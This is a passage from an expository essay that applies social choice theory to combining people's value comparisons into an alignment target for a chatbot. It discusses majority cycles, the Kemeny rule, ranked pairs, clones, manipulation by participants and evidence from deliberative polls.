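| Majority rule | yes | no | yes |
| Dictatorship | yes | yes | no |
| Kemeny rule, ties aside | no | yes | yes |
| Intersection rule | yes | yes | yes |

The intersection rule has every property in the table, but a single objector can remove any edge. A developer who wants a more decisive target has to give up coherence, equal influence or safety from misreporting.

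The high quotas from Section 4 partly solve this problem, because they prevent both cycles and manipulation. The result may not be transitive, though, and making it transitive allows manipulation again.

Suppose a developer uses the majority rule and then adds any edge that transitivity requires. In Section 3's five-person profile, Dina accepts comfort → autonomy but not candour → autonomy. The majority accepts candour → comfort and comfort → autonomy, so the developer adds candour → autonomy. Dina can prevent this by withholding her support for comfort → autonomy, which then gets only two votes. But she also loses comfort → autonomy, so she gains by misreporting only if removing candour → autonomy matters more to her than keeping comfort → autonomy.

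Eckert and Herzberg also give a reason to want independence that has nothing to do with lying. They call a rule individually responsive if it never moves from rejecting a claim to accepting it unless at least one person has done the same. This property is equivalent to independence and monotonicity together. If a developer updated the target each year under such a rule, then for each added edge they could point to at least one person who had newly accepted it. Under the Kemeny rule, a comparison in the target could change even though nobody had changed their mind about it.

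### Preferences with a peak

Nehring and Puppe explain in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice* why some questions avoid the conflict. They start from an older result by the economist Hervé Moulin about options on a line, such as ratings from low to high. A person has single-peaked preferences if they have a favourite point and like options less the further those options are from it in either direction. When everyone's preferences are single-peaked, taking the middle rating is strategyproof.

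The median rating can resist misreporting better than the average, even in a small group. Suppose three people rate one criterion on OpenAI's scale from −10 to 10, and their honest ratings are 2, 4 and 9. The average is 5 and the median is 4. If the person whose honest rating is 2 reports −7 instead, the average drops to the 2 they wanted, but the median stays at 4.

Nehring and Puppe extend single-peaked preferences to judgments and rankings by saying that one result lies between two others if it has every property they share. Someone with single-peaked preferences then prefers result B to result C whenever B lies between their favourite and C. For rankings, this condition is closely related to the closeness assumption above. If no result lies between any two others, every preference is single-peaked, which is the setting of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

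They prove that on sufficiently rich sets of such preferences, strategyproof rules that can select every result must hold a separate vote on each property. Separate majority votes always produce a possible result exactly when every three results have a median, meaning a result that lies between each pair of them. Three ratings on a scale always have a median, but three rankings may not. A median of Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's rankings in Section 1 would have to contain every edge that two of them share: candour → comfort (Ana and Chloe), comfort → autonomy (Ana and Ben) and autonomy → candour (Ben and Chloe). Those edges form a cycle, so no ranking contains them all.

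Ratings are therefore an attractive way to collect values if the scales are independent. Dietrich and List (2026) prove in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the problem returns when at least three numerical questions constrain one another. Suppose three people each divide 100 points among candour, comfort and autonomy.

| | Candour | Comfort | Autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
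| Ana | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Ben | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| Chloe | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Median | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |

The medians do not add up to 100. Averages would, but people can manipulate them by exaggerating. Rescaling the medians would also let people manipulate the result, because each value's share would then depend on answers about the other values.

### Fairer results and weaker guarantees

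A developer may care more about leaving nobody badly dissatisfied than about following majorities. In *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021) study two versions of this aim. They measure a person's dissatisfaction by the number of claims on which the result disagrees with that person. The maximin property requires the result to minimize the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied person, while the equity property requires it to minimize the gap between the most and least dissatisfied people. They prove that no rule with either property is strategyproof.

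People can gain by exaggerating their views when the method seeks a compromise. Suppose six claims are logically connected so that a person can consistently accept none of them, the first two, the first three or all six, but no other combination. If Ana accepts none and Ben accepts the first three, both aims select the first two claims, which leaves Ana with two disagreements and Ben with one. If Ben pretends to accept all six, the fairest compromise appears to be the first three, which are the claims he actually accepts.

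Rules with the maximin property keep two weaker guarantees, that nobody can gain by staying away or by reporting the exact opposite of their views. Rules with the equity property lose both. The first guarantee seems especially useful for a public consultation, because people can always decline to take part.

Botan and Endriss propose another weakening of strategyproofness, called majority-strategyproofness, which requires a rule to prevent gains from lying only when majority voting gives a consistent result before or after the lie. The Kemeny rule has this property if people weigh claims equally, though Botan and Endriss admit that this assumption will not always be justified. The property offers no protection in Dina's four-value example, because a majority cycle among privacy, candour and autonomy exists both before and after she misreports. But if everyone has ranked all the values and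 the developer finds no majority cycle in the submitted rankings, nobody who weighs claims equally can have gained under the Kemeny rule by lying alone.

Manipulation is harder to prevent when people coordinate. Botan, Novaro and Endriss brought this problem into the theory of judgment aggregation in *Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation*. Three people can manipulate even majority voting on unrelated principles by trading votes.

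| | Principle 1 | Principle 2 | Principle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | no | yes |
| Ben | no | yes | no |
| Chloe | yes | no | no |
| Dina | yes | yes | yes |
| Emil | yes | yes | yes |
| Honest majority | yes | yes | yes |

When Ana, Ben and Chloe vote honestly, each agrees with the result on one principle. If all three vote no on every principle, they all fail and each person agrees with the result on two. None of them could have gained by lying alone, so a rule that no individual can manipulate may still be open to an organised campaign.

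### Motives of people who shape a model

People who compare values for an AI model often have good reasons to want it to share their judgments. Dietrich and List describe people who want the group to hold true beliefs and who think their own beliefs are true. The moral graph's question, which of two values is wiser, encourages this attitude. Even people who care only about consequences may want the model to share their judgments. If everyone wants the model to help people in distress but disagrees about whether candour helps, each will want it to adopt their own answer.

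Other participants, like the owner of the oil company, can have reasons to misreport. Someone who sells an unproven remedy may believe that candour matters more than comfort, yet not want a popular chatbot to be candid about the remedy. A person may also expect the developer or the other participants to push the model too far in one direction, and exaggerate to compensate. In both cases, the false comparison would look just like a sincere one.

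People seem most likely to have outcome-oriented motives when they can foresee the outcome. Someone ranking four finished answers about abortion knows which behaviour they are supporting, but someone judging a broad principle usually can't tell which answers will follow from it. Rejecting the principle to prevent one answer may also spoil many others that they like. Reason-oriented behaviour is therefore more plausible for constitutions than for tenure committees, unless a principle has an obvious political use.

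In their 2026 article, Dietrich and List add that whether people act on an opportunity to manipulate depends on what they know about others' judgments and whether they care about being truthful. Some rules are much harder to manipulate than others without knowing those judgments. Dina needed detailed knowledge of the other rankings to plan her lie under the Kemeny rule. A person trying to shift an average needs only a rough idea of whether the others will rate too high or too low. Under premise-based voting, an outcome-oriented person needs no information about the others, since voting against every premise can never help a conclusion they oppose.

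A developer who samples a few hundred strangers, asks each about a handful of value pairs and keeps the answers private until the end can probably expect mostly honest answers, because each person has little influence and little idea how to use it. But in an open online consultation on a contested subject, campaigns can recruit participants and tell them what to say. The developer should then assume that some people care only about the outcome, and should avoid averages and premise-based voting.

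## What is gained and lost by letting each comparison depend on all the others?

Under independence, a rule can't weigh one comparison against another. A developer who drops independence can settle all the comparisons together and overrule the weakest majority when majorities conflict. Suppose that of nine people, four share Ana's ranking from Section 1, three share Ben's and two share Chloe's.

| People | Ranking, highest first |
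|---|---|
| 4 | candour, comfort, autonomy |
| 3 | comfort, autonomy, candour |
| 2 | autonomy, candour, comfort |

Candour beats comfort by 6 to 3, comfort beats autonomy by 7 to 2, and autonomy beats candour by 5 to 4. The majorities still form a cycle, but one of them is much weaker than the others.

### Four ways to break the cycle

The Kemeny rule, which Section 5 introduced, returns the ranking with the fewest total disagreements with the participants. Three values have six possible rankings.

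| Ranking | Candour and comfort | Comfort and autonomy | Candour and autonomy | Total disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| candour, comfort, autonomy | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| comfort, autonomy, candour | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| comfort, candour, autonomy | 6 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| autonomy, candour, comfort | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| candour, autonomy, comfort | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| autonomy, comfort, candour | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |

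The rule chooses candour, comfort, autonomy. It follows the two larger majorities and overrules the five people who rank autonomy above candour.

The same idea works for linked claims of any kind. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) analyses a distance-based procedure that considers only complete and consistent sets of judgments and picks the one with the fewest disagreements with the members' judgments. If majority voting gives a consistent result, the procedure returns it. Otherwise it may return a tie. In the tenure example from Section 2, each member's set of judgments has a total of four disagreements with the other two members' sets, so all three sets tie, although one is for tenure and two are against it.

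Ranked pairs, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the majority comparisons from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here it accepts comfort → autonomy, then candour → comfort, and skips autonomy → candour. The resulting ranking is the same as Kemeny's.

The Borda count gives a value one point each time a participant ranks it above another value, and orders the values by their points. Candour beats comfort by 6 to 3 but loses to autonomy by 5 to 4, while comfort beats autonomy by 7 to 2. Candour and comfort therefore tie with 10 points each, and autonomy gets 7. Comfort's large win over autonomy makes up for its loss to candour, so the count favours values that do well on average over those that win particular contests. Section 9 explains why models trained on pooled comparisons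 tend to behave similarly.

A representative-voter rule returns one participant's own graph, and the choice of participant depends on the profile. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) describes it as a distance-based rule that considers only the judgment sets people submitted. Choosing the submitted ranking with the fewest total disagreements again gives the ranking candour, comfort, autonomy. Endriss and Grandi mention a version that needs less computation and picks the submitted graph closest to the majority result. It can't decide here because each of the three submitted rankings differs from the majority cycle on exactly one edge, and this version ignores how large the majorities are.

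### Which requirements survive

When everyone submits a complete ranking, all four rules return an ordering (possibly with ties, under Borda) and satisfy unanimity and groundedness. Apart from how they break ties, they also satisfy anonymity and monotonicity. They avoid the main defect of the intersection rule, which let a single objector block an edge. But Endriss and colleagues note that for linked claims in general, the distance-based procedure violates most of the standard axioms.

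The rules differ on neutrality between edges, which requires a rule to accept both or neither of two edges that the same people support. Suppose that the list also contains privacy and patience, which everyone ranks below the other three values, and that the five people who rank autonomy above candour are exactly those who rank privacy above patience. Kemeny, ranked pairs and Borda all accept privacy → patience but reject autonomy → candour, although the same people support both. These rules do treat the *values* alike, since swapping two values' names in every ranking swaps them in the result, and this kind of fairness seems to matter most to the public. A representative-voter rule also satisfies the stricter condition on edges, because any participant it picks accepts both edges or neither.

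On paper, the representative-voter rule gives up only independence. It preserves every property that all the individual graphs share, however complicated, because its output is one of those graphs. Its total disagreement is also at most twice the minimum, which Kemeny achieves. The participant closest to the Kemeny ranking already meets this bound. Their distance to any other participant is at most their own distance to the Kemeny ranking plus the other participant's distance to it, and their own distance is no larger than the average participant's.

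But the result is limited to what a single person knows. Each participant in the moral graph study judged three pairs of values, so the rule would have returned at most three edges from 500 people's judgments. With long lists of values, it would also copy the quirks of one person's ranking. It suits a short list that everyone has ranked in full.

### Lying under these rules

Suppose the three people who rank comfort first, autonomy second and candour last all report autonomy, comfort, candour instead. Autonomy now beats comfort 5 to 4 and still beats candour 5 to 4, while candour still beats comfort 6 to 3. This removes the cycle, and the Kemeny result becomes autonomy, candour, comfort, which puts their second choice first instead of their last.

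Five of the nine ranked autonomy above candour, and nobody changed their answer about that pair. Yet the rule placed candour above autonomy before the lie and below it afterwards, which can never happen under an independent rule.

Whether the three have gained depends on what they want. Their second choice has replaced their last choice at the top, but their favourite, comfort, has dropped from second place to last. If they care most about which value the chatbot puts first, they would welcome the change. Counting the pairs that match their own ranking would leave them indifferent, because the honest result and the new one each differ from it on two of the three pairs.

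This lie also needs a coalition. One of the three acting alone can't remove candour from first place, and two can only produce a tie. With three values, no single person can gain under the Kemeny rule if people judge a result by how many pairs it orders their way, though they sometimes can with four (Section 5). A single person who cares only about first place can sometimes gain even with three. Suppose two of the three sincerely hold the ranking autonomy, comfort, candour. The honest result is a tie between a ranking with candour first and one with autonomy first. If the developer breaks the tie in favour of candour, the remaining comfort supporter can put autonomy first by reporting the same ranking as the other two.

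The Kemeny rule does keep one guarantee for any number of values, which Lederer credits to Bossert and Sprumont. If one person lies about their ranking and the result then matches their true ranking on a pair where it otherwise wouldn't, it must also stop matching on at least one pair where it otherwise would. This should deter people who care about the whole target more than it deters people with a single cause.

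Switching to another rule does not solve the problem. Lederer proves that with four or more values and 500 participants, no rule is strategyproof for people who count pairs if it returns the majority ranking whenever the majority comparisons form one. The result covers both Kemeny and ranked pairs. The Borda count does not always follow the majority, but it is easier to manipulate. In the nine-person example, one of the four people who rank candour first can break candour's tie with comfort by reporting candour, autonomy, comfort. The scores become 10 for candour, 9 for comfort and 8 for autonomy, which matches that person's true order. Ranking the main rival last in this way requires little knowledge of how others voted.

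### The list of values affects the result

If the developer removes comfort from the list before anyone votes, only candour and autonomy remain, and autonomy wins by 5 to 4. With comfort on the list, Kemeny and ranked pairs both place candour above autonomy, even though nobody's opinion of either value is different.

Under any rule that always returns an ordering and follows the majority when the list has only two values, removing one value can change how the others are ranked. If the majority preferences among three values form a cycle, a ranking of all three must reverse at least one of them, and removing the third value restores the majority's order for that pair. Arrow's independence condition concerns changes in people's answers, not in the list, but a developer who gives it up to get an ordering should expect the order of two values to depend both on people's answers about other values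 and on which other values are listed. Whoever writes the list then has some power over how the values that remain on it are ranked.

Adding duplicate options is another way to use this power. In the 1934 Oregon governor's election, the Democrat Charles Martin won with 116,677 votes, although the Republican Joe Dunne and Peter Zimmerman, a Republican running as an independent, together got 182,442. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) use this case in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* to introduce clones, options that every voter ranks next to one another. They point out that clones are especially easy to create when people vote on drafts of a text, such as an organisation's guiding principles.

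Suppose the list describes autonomy in several ways, such as "leave decisions to the user" and "respect the user's choices". Each of the nine people ranks these versions next to one another where they had ranked autonomy before, and all nine put them in the same order.

| Copies of autonomy | Kemeny: disagreements with candour first | Kemeny: disagreements with comfort first | Borda points for candour | Borda points for comfort | First under ranked pairs |
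|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 10 | candour |
| 2 | 17 | 18 | 14 | 17 | candour |
| 3 | 24 | 24 | 18 | 24 | candour |
| 4 | 31 | 30 | 22 | 31 | candour |

The Kemeny columns compare the two best rankings throughout, candour > comfort > autonomy and comfort > autonomy > candour. Each extra copy adds seven disagreements to the first but only six to the second. With four copies, the Kemeny rule places comfort above candour, even though six of the nine people prefer candour. Under Borda, one extra copy is enough to put comfort ahead of candour. The copy that everyone likes best can also gain, because it collects points for beating the others. With three copies, it gets 25 points and comes first.

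This matters when a language model writes the list. Halpern and colleagues explain that such models concentrate on a few typical answers and express each in many forms, so the number of variants depends partly on how the developer samples and filters them. A model that merges similar values reduces the number of variants, which can change the result just as much. In the example, merging the four descriptions of autonomy into one would put candour back in first place under the Kemeny rule. A participant who saw only the final ranking could not tell that the merging had changed it.

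### Rules that resist copies

Tideman called a rule independent of clones if adding or removing copies of an option does not change whether one of the copies wins, or which other option does. Ranked pairs has this property if the developer breaks ties in the right way. In the table, it keeps candour first because it processes comfort's large majority over each copy, and candour's majority over comfort, before any copy's narrow majority over candour. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, also has the property. So does the Schulze rule, which compares two options through chains of majority wins, measuring each chain's strength by its weakest win.

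Berker and colleagues explain that ranked pairs loses its protection against clones if it accepts every winner that some way of breaking ties could produce. Using one fixed participant's ranking to break ties restores the protection but violates anonymity. The developer can recover anonymity by running the rule once with each participant as the tie-breaker and accepting all the resulting winners, though this may leave several winners. Ties between margins are bound to be common when each pair has only a handful of judgments, though they may be unusual when 500 people judge every pair.

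Protection against clones also leaves open which clone should win. Berker and colleagues study a stronger property, composition consistency, which requires a rule to choose among groups of clones first and then apply the same rule within the winning group. They prove that no anonymous rule that returns a whole ranking has this property. A developer could therefore rank autonomy fairly against candour and comfort and still have trouble justifying which description of autonomy the model learns.

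Real values are rarely perfect clones, because somebody will see a difference between "respect the user's choices" and "leave decisions to the user". Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, finds that the protection does not generally extend to options that nearly everyone ranks next to each other. Suppose 100 people rank a, b, c, another 100 rank c, b, a, and one person ranks a, c, b. Everyone places b next to c, and everyone except the last person places a next to b. If a wins and the developer then removes it, its near-copy b should win, but c beats b by 101 to 100. Choosing b or c leads to a similar failure, so no rule that follows the majority between two options can pass this test.

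A weaker test requires only that the developer can remove at least one of the two near-copies without affecting the outcome. Ranked pairs and Schulze pass it with three options, as long as there is a single winner. With four or more options, ranked pairs, Schulze and instant-runoff voting can all fail it, no matter how small the share of people who separate the near-copies. In Delemazure's example for ranked pairs, one near-copy wins when both are on the list, but an unrelated option wins if the developer removes either near-copy.

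Such failures need an unusual pattern of votes. Delemazure shows that ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny all pass the weaker test when no pair is tied and the smallest group whose members each beat every option outside it has at most three members. Large elections usually meet the second condition, because a single candidate tends to beat all the others. Delemazure also examined real elections, including 2,581 in which five people ranked four statements that a language model wrote to express their group's opinion. Across the datasets, the closer two options were to being perfect clones, the less often removing one changed the winner, especially under rules that resist perfect clones.

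These findings are encouraging for ranked pairs, but they concern only the winner. An alignment target may also use comparisons lower in the ranking, which near-copies can still distort without anyone noticing. Halpern and colleagues describe another remedy, which gives an option less weight the more options on the list resemble it. This removes the need to find exact duplicates, but someone has to choose how to measure similarity. A measure that treats comfort and kindness as nearly the same will produce a different target from one that separates them.

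Linked claims have the same weakness, because writing a claim twice doubles its weight under the distance-based procedure. If the ballot contains two versions of "deserves tenure", the tenure committee's three-way tie becomes a refusal, because granting tenure produces six disagreements and refusing it can produce as few as five. If the ballot instead contains two versions of each premise, granting tenure produces six disagreements and every refusal at least seven, so the candidate gets tenure. A developer who lists many specific applications of one principle may unintentionally give those applications extra weight.

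### How hard these rules are to compute

Quota rules and the Borda count only require counting, and ranked pairs with a fixed tie-breaker is also quick. The Kemeny rule is harder to compute because the number of possible rankings grows very fast, from 6 for three values to about 3.6 million for ten and more than 10¹²⁸ for 85. Deciding whether some ranking has at most a given number of disagreements is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a method that solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

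The distance-based procedure is slightly harder still. A developer with a device that instantly answered NP questions could ask whether some consistent result has at most K disagreements, find the smallest possible K by repeated halving, and then ask whether a result with that many disagreements contains a particular claim. The number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Endriss and colleagues prove that the procedure is as hard as any problem that can be solved with so few NP questions.

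Outsiders also need to be able to check the result of a public consultation. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2021) proves that checking whether a given ranking is a correct Kemeny result is coNP-complete. A critic who finds a ranking with fewer disagreements can easily prove the developer wrong, but a developer who is right may have no short proof. This is a reason to prefer ranked pairs for a large and contested list of values, because anyone can repeat its steps.

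### Why difficulty protects little

Useful lies might be hard to find if honest results are hard to compute. Endriss and colleagues prove that under premise-based voting, deciding whether someone can bring the result closer to their own judgments by lying is NP-complete, even though the result is easy to compute. They did not study manipulation of the distance-based procedure. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) shows that deciding whether someone can manipulate that procedure is one complexity level higher, among problems thought to remain hard even with a device that instantly answers NP questions. This holds under five definitions of manipulation, which differ in how the liar treats ties.

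These theorems concern the hardest cases, and many lies are easy, such as voting against every premise (Section 5). Endriss and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that theoretical difficulty protects against manipulation in practice.

The Kemeny rule gives manipulators a similar shortcut. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra observe that people who want the group to adopt a particular ranking can do no better than submit it. Switching a vote from V to the desired ranking X reduces X's total disagreements by the distance between V and X, and no rival's total can fall by more than that. In the nine-person example, the three liars could have reported the ranking they ended up with (autonomy, candour, comfort) without working out anything else. It can still be hard to know whether the lie will succeed, but a campaign with little to lose can try it anyway.

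People who care only about which value comes first have to decide which ranking to submit. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra conjecture that this problem is also very hard under the Kemeny rule, but they have proved it only for a variant of a related rule that ignores the size of majorities. With three values, a manipulator can try all six rankings.

A developer who chooses the Kemeny rule must also be able to compute it. Endriss and colleagues suggest that methods developed for the Kemeny rule may make the distance-based procedure fast enough in practice, even though it is hard to compute in the worst case. But a campaigner who guesses the other participants' answers can use the same program to test false rankings until one produces the result they want.

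## Do the conflicts disappear when people deliberate or when contexts are separated?

The impossibility theorems assume that participants may submit any coherent set of comparisons, but real disagreement may be more orderly. If people never submit the combinations that make majority results incoherent, a developer can keep the advantages of majority rule and still get a coherent result.

### When people disagree along one line

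The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles can't occur if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that people like options on a line less the further they are from their favourite (Section 5). Suppose everyone places the three values on a line according to how readily the chatbot tells hard truths, with candour at one end (volunteer them), autonomy in the middle (tell them if the user asks) and comfort at the other end (soften them). Nobody with single-peaked preferences would then rank autonomy last, as Ana does in Section 1. If Ana moves autonomy up to second place, the cycle disappears.

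| | Ranking, highest first |
|---|---|
| Ana | candour, autonomy, comfort |
| Chloe | autonomy, candour, comfort |
| Ben | comfort, autonomy, candour |
| Majority | autonomy, candour, comfort |

With an odd number of people, the winner is always the favourite of the middle person on the line, here Chloe.

The proof again uses the fact that any two majorities share a member. Suppose one majority favours candour over comfort and another favours comfort over autonomy. Someone who belongs to both ranks autonomy last. If a third majority favours autonomy over candour, then by the same reasoning someone ranks candour last and someone ranks comfort last. A cycle among three values therefore requires each value to be ranked last by at least one person. When preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle value last, so no cycle can occur.

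The three people in this argument hold the same rankings as Ana, Ben and Chloe in Section 1. The economist Amartya Sen's condition of value restriction (1966) forbids only such trios of rankings, so it permits more than single-peakedness does. According to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), it guarantees a transitive majority result for any odd number of voters. No looser condition guarantees this if everyone chooses from the same list of permitted rankings. If the list included such a trio, people could divide among the three rankings so that none had a majority, and majority voting would produce a cycle.

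Single-peakedness is harder to satisfy as the list of values grows. Four of the six possible rankings of three values fit a given line, but only 512 of the 3.6 million rankings of ten do. Majorities can still form a cycle when almost everyone's ranking fits the line. If 50 people hold Ana's original ranking, 50 hold Ben's and one holds Chloe's, everyone except that one person fits a line with comfort in the middle. Yet candour beats comfort by 51 to 50, comfort beats autonomy by 100 to 1, and autonomy beats candour by 51 to 50.

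### The same idea for linked claims

Linked claims don't always have a natural order, so List orders the people instead. A profile is unidimensionally aligned if the people can be ordered from left to right so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all to the left or all to the right of those who reject it. In the next example, five people are ordered by how much they want the chatbot to intervene, and everyone agrees that it should give the warning if and only if both principles hold.

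| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dina | Emil | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour ranks above comfort? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| May raise new subjects? | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Should give the warning? | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

The supporters of each claim are grouped at one end of the line, so if they form a majority, they include Chloe in the middle. The same is true of the opponents. The majority therefore agrees with Chloe on every claim, and it is consistent because Chloe is. The three people in the Section 2 dilemma can't be lined up this way, because each disagrees with both of the others on some claim and so would have to stand at one of the two ends.

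In *Majority voting on restricted domains*, Dietrich and List (2010) found more general conditions. Some rely on ordering the claims instead of the people. One of these, described in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, requires the claims each person accepts to be consecutive in that order. Another condition extends Sen's value restriction to judgments and needs no order. It requires every minimally inconsistent set to contain two claims that nobody accepts together.

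| | Candour ranks above comfort? | May raise new subjects? | Should give the warning? | May use humour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | no | yes | no | yes |
| Chloe | no | no | no | no |
| Majority | no | yes | no | no |

The danger is that majorities accept both principles but reject the warning. Here nobody both ranks candour above comfort and rejects the warning. Any two majorities share at least one member, so those two positions cannot both have majority support. These three people are not aligned, because of the unrelated question about humour, but they still satisfy value restriction.

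*Majority voting on restricted domains* also shows that, for a large class of restrictions, if any rule meets certain democratic conditions, majority rule is the only one that does. That is a strong argument for using it when disagreement is orderly, but it is hard to know that it will be. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) calls unidimensional alignment "a very demanding condition" and says there is no reason to expect it where disagreement has several sources. Values seem to be such a case, because a person's views on candour may be a poor guide to their views on privacy.

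A developer can still check for cycles after collecting the answers, but has to decide beforehand how to handle any that appear. Ranked pairs (Section 6) is a reasonable choice, although someone may then gain by creating a cycle.

### Does deliberation create this structure?

Some supporters of deliberative democracy hope that discussion will make disagreement more orderly by helping people agree on what they disagree about, even if they still prefer different answers. List calls this meta-agreement. In a discussion of energy policy, for example, participants may come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness. They then place coal, gas and wind on a line from cheapest to cleanest, and each person ranks the three by how close they are to that person's favourite.

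*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) reported the first empirical test of this idea, using nine Deliberative Polls that covered thirteen issues. In such a poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public and send balanced briefing materials to those who will attend. The participants spend a weekend meeting in moderated small groups and questioning competing experts, then answer the original questions again. Between 132 and 343 people ranked three to five options on each issue.

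The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along one common line. They expected less change on issues that the public had already discussed widely.

| Prior public attention | Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| High | 3 | 75% | 74% |

Across all thirteen issues, the share rose by an average of ten percentage points. The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share tax revenue. Agreement on the best option fell slightly on average, so the rise wasn't simply a result of participants coming to agree. On the ten issues where the researchers could measure knowledge, the share rose by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5 points among those who knew less. This suggests that learning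 played a part, although people who end up well informed may differ in other ways.

The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. Nine of the thirteen issues came from polls for Texas electricity companies. With three options, some ordering of them along a line always fits at least two-thirds of people who report no ties, so 75% is not far above the minimum. Even before the discussion, every issue had an option that no other option beat in a majority vote, so the polls show movement towards a condition that makes cycles less likely, but they don't show deliberation removing a cycle at the top.

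The closest cases to a ranking of values are the two polls in which people ranked five broad goals for electricity supply, such as low cost and environmental quality. After a weekend of discussion, the share of participants whose rankings fit a common line rose from 24% to 36% in one poll and from 24% to 33% in the other, so about two-thirds still didn't fit.

An experiment within the New Haven poll gives better evidence that discussion caused the change. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned half of the small groups to discuss tax sharing first and the other half to discuss the local airport first. By the midpoint, the single-peaked share on tax sharing had risen by 21 points among those who had discussed it and by 7 points among those who had not. After the groups switched topics, it rose by 21 points among those now discussing tax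 sharing and fell by 2 points among those who had already discussed it. On the airport, which local newspapers had covered heavily, the formal discussion had little if any effect. This poll is one of the nine in the larger study, so the experiment is not an independent replication.

Later research covers more events but measures other outcomes. *How Deliberation Happens* examines 19 forums and finds that an index of deliberative reasoning rose in the vast majority, with the largest increases where organisers had first done group-building. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) covers two online polls with 6,342 and 1,529 participants across 32 countries. Deliberation reshuffled opinions more than surveys alone did on over 90% of questions, but participants moved closer together on some issues and further apart on others. Neither finding shows whether participants' rankings became more single-peaked.

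In the simulations in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021), deliberation tended to produce incoherent group preferences when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, replicated some of these simulations and built a model in which people also revise their views of where each option stands. Deliberation reduced cycles in that model. But Sahrani proves that deliberation is not strategyproof in a variety of circumstances, so a developer who relies on discussion gives people another opportunity to misreport.

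Sahrani also summarises an objection by Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello, who argue that meta-agreement requires a great deal of unanimity. Everyone must understand the line the same way and put every option in the same place on it. The reasons at the two ends must also exclude each other, because someone who accepts both may start to care about the balance between them, which adds another dimension. This objection seems especially serious for value comparisons, where people often consider a value wiser because it balances others.

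Deliberation therefore looks most useful when people choose among a few options on a question they haven't thought much about, such as whether a chatbot may raise new subjects. It is less promising for abortion, or for a list of 85 values.

### A separate graph for each context

Some conflicts arise only because people have different situations in mind. Ana may rank candour above comfort because she imagines a patient with worrying symptoms, while Ben ranks comfort higher because he imagines a bereaved parent. If the developer specifies the situation, as in the moral graph, Ana and Ben may agree about both cases. A separate graph for each context can then record both rankings without contradiction.

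But people can also disagree about the same situation. If Ana, Ben and Chloe hold their original rankings for bereaved parents, the graph for that context still contains the original cycle. The theorems apply to each context separately, so an independent rule that is fair to participants and guarantees transitivity must still be the intersection rule. Dividing contexts more finely doesn't change this, because raters can disagree even about the answers to a single prompt, which is the level at which Halpern and colleagues analyse reward learning.

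Someone also has to draw the boundaries. Suppose a developer collects 30 comparisons about bereavement and 30 about serious illness.

| Context | Candour above comfort | Comfort above candour |
|---|---|---|
| Bereavement | 12 | 18 |
| Serious illness | 20 | 10 |
| Both together | 32 | 28 |

If the developer treats these as one context, the chatbot puts candour first with bereaved users too, against the majority view on bereavement. Even if the developer keeps the contexts separate, a recently bereaved user may ask about their own symptoms. The developer or the model must then choose which graph applies, a choice the participants haven't voted on.

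Narrow contexts also leave less evidence for each one. If 500 people give three comparisons each, 20 equally common contexts get only 75 comparisons apiece. The contexts may also be logically linked. If participants agree that the chatbot should have a general policy of candour if and only if candour ranks first in both bereavement and illness, majority voting can produce a contradiction: a majority can rank candour first in each context while a majority rejects the general policy.

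### A separate target for each group

Dividing people into groups works in much the same way. The nine people in Section 6 held three different rankings, so a developer could train one model for each ranking and give every participant exactly what they asked for. But this only works if the people in each group already agree. If the developer groups people by country or language, each group may contain all three rankings and produce its own cycle. Only a group of one is certain to have no internal conflict, so guaranteeing that would require a personal model for everyone.

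Personal models are attractive when a choice mainly affects the user, such as how gently a chatbot discusses that person's own grief. They don't help when the choice affects other people. Suppose a user mentions a gas leak that endangers the neighbours but doesn't want to discuss it. A model that puts the user's autonomy first might drop the subject, and the neighbours would have had no say in the choice of model. The same problem arises with the political campaigns in Section 1. Such questions need a common answer, so the developer has to return to combining everyone's views on them. Someone also has to decide which questions are private.

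### Are the individual comparisons coherent?

The theorems assume that individuals are coherent and show that a group of them can still be incoherent. Averaging can also make incoherent choices look coherent.

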